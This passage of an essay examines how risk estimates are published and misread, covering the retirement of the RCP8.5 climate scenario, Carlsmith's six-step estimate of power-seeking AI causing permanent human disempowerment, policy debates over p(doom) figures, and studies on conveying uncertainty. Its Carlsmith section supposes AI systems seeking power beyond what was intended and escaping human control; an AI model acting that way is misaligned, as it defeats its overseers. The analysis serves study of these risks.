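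The new highest scenario, called High, isn't reassuring. It assumes that governments abandon climate policies and that clean energy gets cheaper more slowly. Its median warming is 3.3°C, with a range from 2.6 to 4.4°C. Judging from that range, the chance of passing 4°C by 2100 would be roughly one in seven if emissions followed High. Hausfather and colleagues note the irony of Trump celebrating the end of RCP8.5 while his administration rolls back climate policy, as High assumes governments will.

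It is harder to say how much of the drop from RCP8.5 represents progress. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new current-policy scenario, which reached 2.8°C in the April version, with the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C. By that measure, policy and technology have removed about 0.7°C of expected warming, and the other 1°C of the gap between RCP8.5 and current policy was never likely to happen. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that emissions cuts had since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues suspect it may never have been particularly plausible. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because it depends on what would have happened without the policies.

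The disagreement affects how much credit anyone can claim for the improvement. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) says the end of RCP8.5 suggests the Paris Agreement "is yielding results". Policies adopted since 2015 probably did help, but Hausfather and colleagues say it is hard to isolate the agreement's effect, and they think clean energy would have become cheaper without it. Taking credit for the whole drop repeats the mistake of assuming the world was heading for RCP8.5.

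### The "admission"

Pielke drew wider attention to the paper on 29 April with a post titled *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*. Late on 16 May, Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and said that the UN's leading climate committee had "just admitted" that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He also said that Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans and fund "bogus research programs".

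This is distortion, because it changes who spoke and what they said. The committee he presumably meant, the IPCC, did not write the paper and doesn't produce scenarios. No one admitted that a projection was wrong, either. A projection is an estimate of how much warming would follow from certain emissions, so lower emissions don't refute it. The team wrote that such emissions had *become* implausible, which is a claim about the present.

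Conservative media repeated and extended the claim. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors them, collected examples.

| Claim | Who made it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The IPCC "quietly adjusted" its scenarios | New York Post | Another group did it, with webinars in 2023 and an open review in May 2024 |
| The UN "rescinded all dire predictions" | Greg Gutfeld, Fox News | Current policies still lead to about 2.9°C by 2100 |
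| The scenario with the highest emissions "is impossible" | Michael Shellenberger on Fox News | The team called such emissions implausible, and called plausibility "a subjective judgment" |

Although GB News quoted the team's reasons correctly, it headlined its report *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*. The word "admit" turned a routine update into news. Schmidt points out that the modellers have drawn up new scenarios for each round since the 1990s.

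Some on the right used the paper less crudely. *National Review*'s editors attacked activists for relying on a flawed scenario, but conceded that the team's explanation could justify current climate policy. Pielke wrote in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the new scenarios don't reduce the "huge magnitude" of the task of moving away from fossil fuels. He also went beyond the paper's wording by writing that it had found a third scenario, SSP3-7.0, implausible. The inference is reasonable, because the team describes its High scenario as "as high as plausible" and SSP3-7.0 is higher.

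Some defenders of climate science also got things wrong. Media Matters and Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, both credited the revision to the IPCC, the same mistake Trump made. The New Republic wrote that ice sheets are already melting faster "than they do in RCP8.5". A reader would think that today's melting exceeds what scientists expected in a world more than 4°C warmer. Schmidt's point was that some ice sheet models are not sensitive enough.

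### How fast the corrections came

The scientists replied quickly. Hausfather and colleagues published their explanation on 18 May, two days after Trump's post. McSweeney and colleagues published a fact-check for the climate news site Carbon Brief on 19 May, and Schmidt and the IPCC responded on 20 May. The IPCC had taken about two months to express regret after the mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

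The IPCC issued an accurate but narrow statement. It said that some reports had "incorrectly attributed" the paper to the IPCC, and that the IPCC doesn't own the scenarios it assesses. It declined to comment on individual papers, and it didn't mention Trump or address the claim that somebody had admitted an error. The IPCC's error procedure covers only errors the IPCC itself makes, so it had no established way to correct the president.

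Van Vuuren gave FactCheck.org the clearest explanation, comparing the scenarios to estimates of when a driver will arrive. At the start, the driver has to allow for a traffic jam. Later, the driver knows whether there was one, so the range of possible arrival times shrinks, but the early estimate wasn't a mistake. This explains why the range of scenarios narrows as 2100 approaches, but not the part of the drop that, according to Hausfather, corrects a scenario people had treated as a likely outcome.

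There is little sign that the corrections changed what Trump's allies said. When asked whether Trump had meant the IPCC, a White House spokeswoman didn't answer directly and said he "continues to be 'Right! Right! Right!'" Media Matters lists eleven articles and broadcasts from 17 to 29 May. Three came after the day of the IPCC's statement, all on the same Fox Business programme. The smaller number could mean the corrections worked, but news stories usually fade within a week anyway. The list also includes only coverage that Media Matters objects to, so it can't show what share of all coverage was misleading.

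The claim did spread. Spratt (2026) lists a headline in *The Australian* about "climate doomsday scenarios" and one in the *Washington Post* that began "The climate apocalypse?" In *View*, the National Emergency Briefing in Britain prepared an answer to the claim for people talking to members of parliament. These examples don't show how many people believed it.

The lasting effect may be on regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *RCP8.5*, argues that the scenario was used in tens of thousands of studies and misinformed "numerous costly climate-themed regulations". Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told The New Republic she fears that officials will now discard any study that used it. Some studies should be re-examined, particularly those that estimate the cost of expected damage using RCP8.5 alone. But a study of what 3°C of warming does to crops remains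 valid whichever scenario the researchers used to reach 3°C.

### What the modellers could have done

The modellers can't be responsible for everything that politicians do with their work, but they could have made the misreading harder.

Better names would have been the easiest improvement. Outsiders could not tell from the name "RCP8.5" what the scenario represented, so they relied on whatever description came with it, often "business as usual". The new scenarios have names such as High, Medium and Low, and the set no longer includes a no-policy baseline. Van Vuuren and colleagues also write that High is clearly not a "business-as-usual" scenario. Pielke expects some people to treat it as one anyway, and he is probably right, though they would have to ignore both the name and the warning.

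The Medium scenario will probably cause more trouble. The team says that people shouldn't consider it "most likely", but it assumes that current policies continue, and van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that the world is approximately following it. Journalists will reasonably take that as a forecast. If emissions then fall faster than in the scenario, somebody will claim that scientists have admitted another mistake.

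A stated likelihood would have dealt with this more directly. The modellers have so far refused to give one, and the new paper explains why. Methods exist for putting probabilities on future emissions, but they require "subjective judgments that are not widely shared across the community". Emissions also depend on governments, which may change their plans after reading the scenarios.

These difficulties are real, but the team already makes judgements about likelihood. It defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and it expects people to find the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle. Van Vuuren now says that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". If its creators believed that in 2011, they could have printed it beside the name. Pielke complains that climate scientists never systematically assessed whether their worst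 case was plausible, and on this point he has the stronger argument. When experts give no probability, readers form their own estimates. Many assumed that RCP8.5 was likely, while the White House called its assumptions "highly unlikely", and there was no official estimate to check either view against.

If RCP8.5's creators had written "we think there is less than a 10 percent chance of emissions this high", researchers would have found it awkward to call the scenario business as usual. The announcement in 2026 would have been that an unlikely scenario had become even less likely, which is hard to present as an admission of error. Publishing a probability might also have hurt the creators. An official who wanted to exclude RCP8.5 under the 2025 order could have quoted their own figure. And in 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in coal, they might have said 25 percent and looked alarmist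 later. But a 25 percent forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, and people remember the scenario as a failed prediction even though it had no probability attached.

The modellers wouldn't have to agree on one figure. Pielke estimates in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that perhaps two hundred people develop these scenarios. Someone could ask each of them how likely emissions are to exceed those in High if governments keep their current policies, and how likely if governments repeal them. Publishing the median and the spread would show how much the modellers disagree, and stating the policy assumptions would make clear that governments can change the outcome.

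More frequent revisions would also have helped. The modellers update the scenarios every six to seven years, and Schmidt thinks they could do it annually if funders made that a priority. RCP8.5 and its successor served as the highest scenario for about 15 years, and Hausfather calculates that the highest warming figure for 2100 fell from 4.9°C to 3.3°C over that time. Spread evenly, the change would have been about 0.1°C a year, too small to make headlines. *AI 2027* revises its dates every few months, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, which makes any single change harder to portray as a surrender.

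Climate modellers have a good reason to keep scenarios fixed, because a full set of model runs is slow and expensive, taking years. But they could still revise their assessment of how plausible each scenario is. Peters and a colleague have done part of this since 2012 by updating a chart every year that compares real emissions with the four pathways, so anyone could see real emissions diverging from RCP8.5. But the chart was separate from the scenario data, so a consultant could download the RCP8.5 data without looking at it.

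The release schedule also weakened the replies in May. The team had published its design in April with placeholder figures, and an embargo prevented anyone from posting the final scenario data, or analysis of them, until 1 September. Scientists therefore had to argue from the placeholders when public attention was highest. In July Pielke used a public archive to report that fossil fuel emissions in High were another fifth lower than in April, and the title of his post described this as a further retreat. Embargoes let the people who produced the data publish first, but for a revision that Schmidt says had been "expected for literally years", it would have been better to release the paper, the final data and a plain explanation on the same day.

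## Whether to publish a number at all

The researchers who designed RCP8.5 gave it no likelihood, and readers supplied their own. People who study extinction from AI also have to choose whether to publish a probability, and they disagree. Some publish one because they think vague words are worse. Others think governments should ignore such probabilities, even when they are carefully explained. A recent proposal would have estimators also publish numbers for how much they don't know. Many people with relevant knowledge say nothing, sometimes because they expect others to misuse whatever they say.

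### Carlsmith's six steps

Most published p(doom) figures come without any working. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, showed his. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant to give them and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. He split it into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened. Then he multiplied:

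0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith used numbers because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" communicates less and makes it harder to disagree productively. Soares's reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, supports this point. It praised the report and agreed with its conclusion, but put the chance above 77 percent. If both had written "significant risk", readers would not have known that their estimates differed at least fifteenfold.

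The steps also show where people disagree. Two other reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, filled in their own figures.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 75% | 77% |
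| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
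| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% |

Thorstad's result is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, but he is slightly more confident that people will be able to build such systems. Steps 3 and 5 account for a factor of 32,000, so they should argue about those. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad has since disputed an assumption behind several of the steps, that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps them achieve it. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, which its leading defenders haven't established. A reader who finds this persuasive can lower steps 3 and 4 and keep the rest. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" was published without steps, so readers can't adjust it this way.

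The method has a known bias. If people hesitate to put any step above 90 percent, multiplying six steps gives at most 53 percent and multiplying ten gives at most 35, whatever the evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks what it would take for a catastrophe, while Lifland would ask what it would take to reach a safe state. If safety needs six things to go right and people give each 90 percent, the same habit produces a 47 percent chance of disaster. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and still got about 5 percent, but he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six.

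The product also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimates were rough. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ran from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Given that much variation, decimal places are misleading. The essay *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why* has two in its title, although its writer gives a round 30 percent for one step, whether developers could catch a rogue AI in time. The essay is better than its title, because the writer revisited the estimate a year later and explained that recent loss-of-control incidents had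 made that step look more hopeful.

### From 5 percent to more than 10

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He put it in the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities, and left the old figures visible. This was a good way to revise a number, except that he gave no reason in the note. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report for newcomers, mentions the increase in one sentence, also without a reason. Readers could conclude that he had discovered something alarming, or that he had made up both numbers.

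Carlsmith gave his reason in a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had put the chance of the first step, that people can build such systems at all, at 65 percent, so an overall risk of 5 percent implied a risk of only about 8 percent if the systems arrived. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He had noticed that his overall figure didn't match what he thought about one part of it, without learning much that was new.

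A critic can cite the doubling of Carlsmith's estimate as evidence that a p(doom) only reflects the forecaster's mood, and the criticism is partly fair. But Carlsmith had published a range of 1 to 40 percent with the original figure, and the new estimate lies well inside it. Quoting the doubling without the range makes the revision look more dramatic than it was.

The essay also gives a rule for how much an estimate should move. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If it is 5 percent now, and there is a chance *q* that it will rise to at least 10, then *q* × 10 can't exceed 5, so *q* is at most one half. In general, the chance that an estimate will grow *x*-fold is at most 1 in *x*. One doubling is therefore unremarkable, but someone at Thorstad's 0.00002 percent should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent.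 Carlsmith thinks people who find they were badly wrong should ignore consistency with their old figure and "just say 'oops'". He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop them more often than logic does.

Other people's reactions were fairly mild. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had objected that an estimate of about 5 percent showed "an awful lot of confidence" that things would go well, so Carlsmith moved towards his critics when he raised it. Readers of the later essay mostly discussed its reasoning. One pointed out that a consistent person shouldn't expect to keep swinging between 20 and 30 percent. By that standard, moods that move an estimate between 1 and 10 percent aren't responses to evidence.

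Carlsmith had described 0.00002 percent as one in 500,000, and another reader wrongly corrected this to one in 50 million. The correct figure, which the essay now gives, is one in 5 million. Since even people interested in such calculations can be wrong by a factor of ten, publishers should probably write very small risks in the form "1 in 5 million" from the start.

### The argument for keeping these numbers out of policy

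In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids a company to release a model for anyone to download, the company and its users lose something and deserve an explanation. A forecaster's estimate of 10 percent doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it.

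Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Extinction from AI has no such group. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

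A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to rarer, larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated when powerful AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people could control such an AI.

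That leaves personal judgement, which again raises the problem of track records. Being good at predicting elections wouldn't make a forecaster credible on whether aliens will land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, but one of their reasons is weak. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will report the top of their range. But if a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent, reporting the average, about 0.5 percent, gives the best expected score, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's footnotes implies. That is also the right figure to bet on, so the rule doesn't inflate the estimate.

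The argument about reasons is much stronger, and policymakers' use of the numbers supports it. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want each forecast to come with its method and evidence. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways. This is a good objection, because a claim about what raises the risk of extinction is also a probability judgement and rests on no more past cases than a p(doom) does.

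### Acting on a rough estimate

A government that decides to leave AI alone is also betting on how large the risk is. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. It is worth the money if

*p* × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means any *p* above 0.2 percent. Officials who reject the measure as too expensive are acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not they ever name a number. To decide, they need to know only which side of 0.2 percent the risk is on. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction and the AI experts' 3 percent are both above it, so the dispute between them makes no difference here.

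The arithmetic also shows what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. A measure costing $1 trillion would need a risk above 20 percent, and neither group's median is close to that. But $10 trillion is far too low a value for the loss from extinction. At $1 million for each of eight billion lives, the loss is $8,000 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.025 percent, and both medians are well above it. Some people would also count all future generations, and then almost any risk would justify almost any cost. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the value placed on the loss rather than on the probability.

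Another reader of their essay raised the further problem that *p* has to be the risk without the measure. If everyone were sure that engineers would divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but that would be a bad reason to dismiss the engineers. For AI, it is hard to say what "without safety measures" means, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

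The philosopher Huw Price defends acting on rough estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which he wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100.

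Price considers the objection that AI risk has no well-grounded probabilities. He replies that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers often have to work with contested figures from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about decisions, but the comparison makes AI forecasters look better informed than they are. The engineers had designed the part that failed and knew how it behaved in the cold, so they had something like the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI.

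He also considers whether his principle would forbid everything, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". But critics say those estimates have no basis, so his answer won't persuade them.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring it could mean losing everything. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict others, because coercion needs a justification. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Price is discussing what deserves serious attention, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing what justifies taking away freedom. A government could reasonably fund safety research and draw up emergency plans based on a 1 percent estimate that nobody can verify. It should need much better evidence to ban a technology,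 and an intermediate level of evidence to make companies report accidents.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble comes from asking for one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

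The person knows of one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. They also know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. Lohn calls this 4/6 the Plausibility, the share that the evidence against a star leaves open. Someone who has to give a single probability might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures the person's ignorance, and it would close if they saw the other three sides.

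Lohn would record an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C* and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. The single probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance. Two experts can therefore both say "25 percent" with very different levels of ignorance.

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
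|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant, as if AI were a die with known sides. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence there is runs three to one against a catastrophe. A government should treat these views differently, because research could change the second expert's mind quickly but would hardly affect the first's. The second expert's 25 percent is also fragile. If *C* rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability rises to 50 percent, while Plausibility doesn't change.

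Lohn uses this to reinterpret a disagreement between sceptics who put the risk at 0.1 percent and a concerned group who put it at 25 percent. Both could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had much more ignorance. They would then be disagreeing about how strong the case for safety is. But this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn says the two groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differ as well.

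The method runs into trouble when it is used to combine experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4 percent. Lohn admits that the available rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes", so anyone who wanted a high or a low figure could choose the rule that gives it.

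A headline would probably include only one of the three numbers. A campaigner could print "AI catastrophe 99.7 percent plausible" and a company could print "Expert has 0.1 percent belief in AI doom", and both would be quoting the same person accurately. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may prompt more aggressive policy. He sees the familiarity of the two words as an advantage, but it may be a disadvantage, because most people would take "plausible" to mean fairly likely. The experiments with the IPCC's vocabulary suggest that a definition printed elsewhere wouldn't correct them.

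Questions about the evidence behind a probability are more useful than the probability itself. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. Experts can answer both questions in a few sentences, and an answer such as "I say 25 percent, but I have almost nothing to go on" is harder to turn into a misleading figure than 0.997.

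### What happens when experts keep quiet

Researchers had reasons to stay silent about AI risk well before companies faced lawsuits over it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes the argument that public discussion of the danger could threaten research funding and lead to regulation. Another reason is fear of being misquoted, which won't have eased when reporters misdated Hubinger's post within a day.

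Researchers sometimes have good reason not to publish a probability. A researcher who says 10 percent mainly because Hinton does adds little information, and twenty such researchers look like a consensus when they are mostly repeating one estimate. Describing exactly how an AI could cause a disaster may help someone bring it about, though the probability alone rarely would. Forecasts about cooperation can also undermine it. If a minister announces a 90 percent chance that a rival country will break an agreement on AI, the rival has less reason to keep it.

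But silence harms everyone else. In their research agenda on preventing extinction, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) count silence among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. They worry that false alarms could make the subject embarrassing, that political parties could adopt opposite positions on it, and that it could sound too much like science fiction. Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists may already understate risks for fear of seeming alarmist. Critch and Krueger add that people who don't discuss their views lose the chance to have them corrected. They want somebody to check whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly.

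Silence also skews the published estimates, because people don't stay silent at random. If seven researchers privately put the risk at 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, the median is 5 percent. If the three most worried keep quiet to avoid looking like alarmists, the published median is 1.5 percent. If the three least worried keep quiet because they don't think the subject is worth posting about, it is 15 percent. The two published medians differ tenfold, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. The first pattern seems more likely inside a company preparing to sell shares, and the second on social media.

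When no number is published, the people who lose most are those with no other way to learn what insiders think, such as legislators, small investors and the public. Managers at an AI company may well already know what their worried staff think. NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the space shuttle's failure rate differed by a factor of a thousand, and Feynman collected the engineers' figure only after *Challenger*'s crew had died.

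If cautious researchers don't publish their estimates, campaigners, executives with a product to sell, and commentators who are certain of disaster or safety will still publish theirs. A researcher who withholds a well-explained 3 percent can't be misquoted on it, but the public debate will then consist mostly of estimates from people who worried less about getting it wrong.

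## What the cases share and how to publish an estimate

Researchers who decide to publish an estimate can learn from what happened to earlier estimates. The table compares eight cases, five from AI and three from older fields.

| Case | Kind of number | What people dropped | Who gained | How the publisher answered | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's "more than 10%" | Subjective probability | The ten-year deadline, and that it was his own view | Campaigners, news sites | Anthropic defended its safeguards; no known correction of the date | No |
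| Surveys on extinction | Medians and shares | "Or similarly severe disempowerment"; how the question was worded | Campaigners quoting the share, sceptics quoting the median | Replies to critics; questions and answers released | Partly |
| METR's time horizons | Measurement with an interval | The 50 percent success rate | People predicting rapid automation | A note on misreadings, corrections, new tasks | Partly |
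| Incident counts and forecasts | Counts, conditional forecasts | Growth in AI use; the conditions | Campaigners, headline writers | Caveats in a separate guide or deep in the paper | Hardly |
| Laboratories' risk reports | Words such as "low", a few measurements | Ranges, baselines, "plausibly" | Plaintiffs | METR published fuller figures; the companies said little about the lawsuit | METR's figures did |
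| US election forecasts | Model-based forecast | The underdog's real chance | Perhaps Trump, if Democrats stayed at home | Odds and simulated results instead of percentages | Unknown |
| The IPCC's vocabulary | Words with fixed ranges | The ranges (the glacier claim was simply wrong) | Opponents of climate rules | Dismissal, then regret, then an error procedure | Too late for the glaciers |
| RCP8.5 | Scenario | The assumption of no climate policy | Trump and opponents of climate rules | Explanations within days | Little sign of it |

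In these cases, people usually repeat the digits correctly but drop the deadline, the condition or the definition of the event, which often appear in another sentence, a chart's heading or an appendix. The result is usually more alarming than the original, though in 2016 many readers treated Trump's 29 percent chance of winning as no chance at all. These cases are famous largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often people quote estimates correctly.

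Opponents often present a revision as a retreat, as Trump did with RCP8.5. A revision is easier to attack when it is large, rare and outside what the publisher had allowed for. RCP8.5 had no stated likelihood, so its replacement looked like a collapse. Carlsmith's new estimate and METR's corrected time horizons were easier to defend because Carlsmith and METR had already given wide ranges.

The cases also differ in ways that affect the advice. Election forecasters can earn trust through their track record, while people who estimate extinction risk have to earn it by showing their reasoning, as Carlsmith did. A person can correct a misquotation in one line the same day. An institution tends to respond slowly and narrowly, but it can keep a log of corrections after the staff who made them have left. Better wording helps against distortion and some selective citation, but not against the misuse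 of accurate quotations.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Publishers often leave out ranges because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear was justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, some people read that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". People then rated their trust from 1 to 7. The other topics were tigers in India and global temperature.

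| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The researchers combined the experiments using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21.

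A range works best with a central figure beside it. In the third experiment, "by between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the number, while "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, which is encouraging for anyone with a very uncertain estimate. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make people think the number was less certain either.

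These were all facts about the present or past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then tested a forecast. They told some of 2,309 British adults to expect about 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number. But a forecast of next week's deaths in a country that counts them daily is much easier to believe than a probability of something that has never happened, which neither team tested.

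Reviews of the field find that communicating uncertainty has small effects on trust and credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, though most of the studies used invented communicators whom participants had no reason to like or dislike. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) separated kinds of uncertainty across 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while uncertainty about whether experts agree slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). Experts disagree a great deal about AI risk, so a publisher who shows the full spread of opinion should expect to lose a little credibility.

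Averages can hide differences between readers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that people who already agree with a finding will trust it less if it is presented with uncertainty. If so, readers who already share a laboratory's conclusion might trust its estimate less when it includes a range. Van der Bles' team found no such pattern for immigration figures. People's attitudes affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the range.

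The best reason to admit uncertainty is that the number may change. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. Half read that it was 60 percent effective, and the others read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the announcement equally. They then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40 percent, and trust fell further among those who had read the exact figure (*d* = 0.34).

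The new figure was outside the cautious range too, so people seem to have given credit for admitting doubt even though the range was wrong. The cautious announcement also used softer words throughout, so the experiment can't show how much the range contributed. Charlotte Dries, who led a similar experiment, draws the same conclusion about changing evidence in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

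### Warning readers in advance

A publisher can also warn readers how others are likely to misuse a number. Psychologists call the general method inoculation, or prebunking. It involves warning people about a misleading technique and showing them a mild example with a rebuttal before they encounter a real case.

The method has worked well when the warning closely matched the test. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed about half of 521 British adults a short video on emotional manipulation in headlines, with examples such as changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. Everyone then rated how manipulative eight climate headlines were, from 1 to 7. People who watched the drawing video rated the extreme headlines 1.09 points higher than the ordinary ones, while people who watched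 the warning rated them 2.01 points higher (*d* = 0.68). The warning hardly changed ratings of the ordinary headlines, so it didn't make people suspicious of everything. But the ratings came minutes after the video, and the effect on sharing was tiny.

In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos of this kind consistently helped people tell credible from manipulative content.

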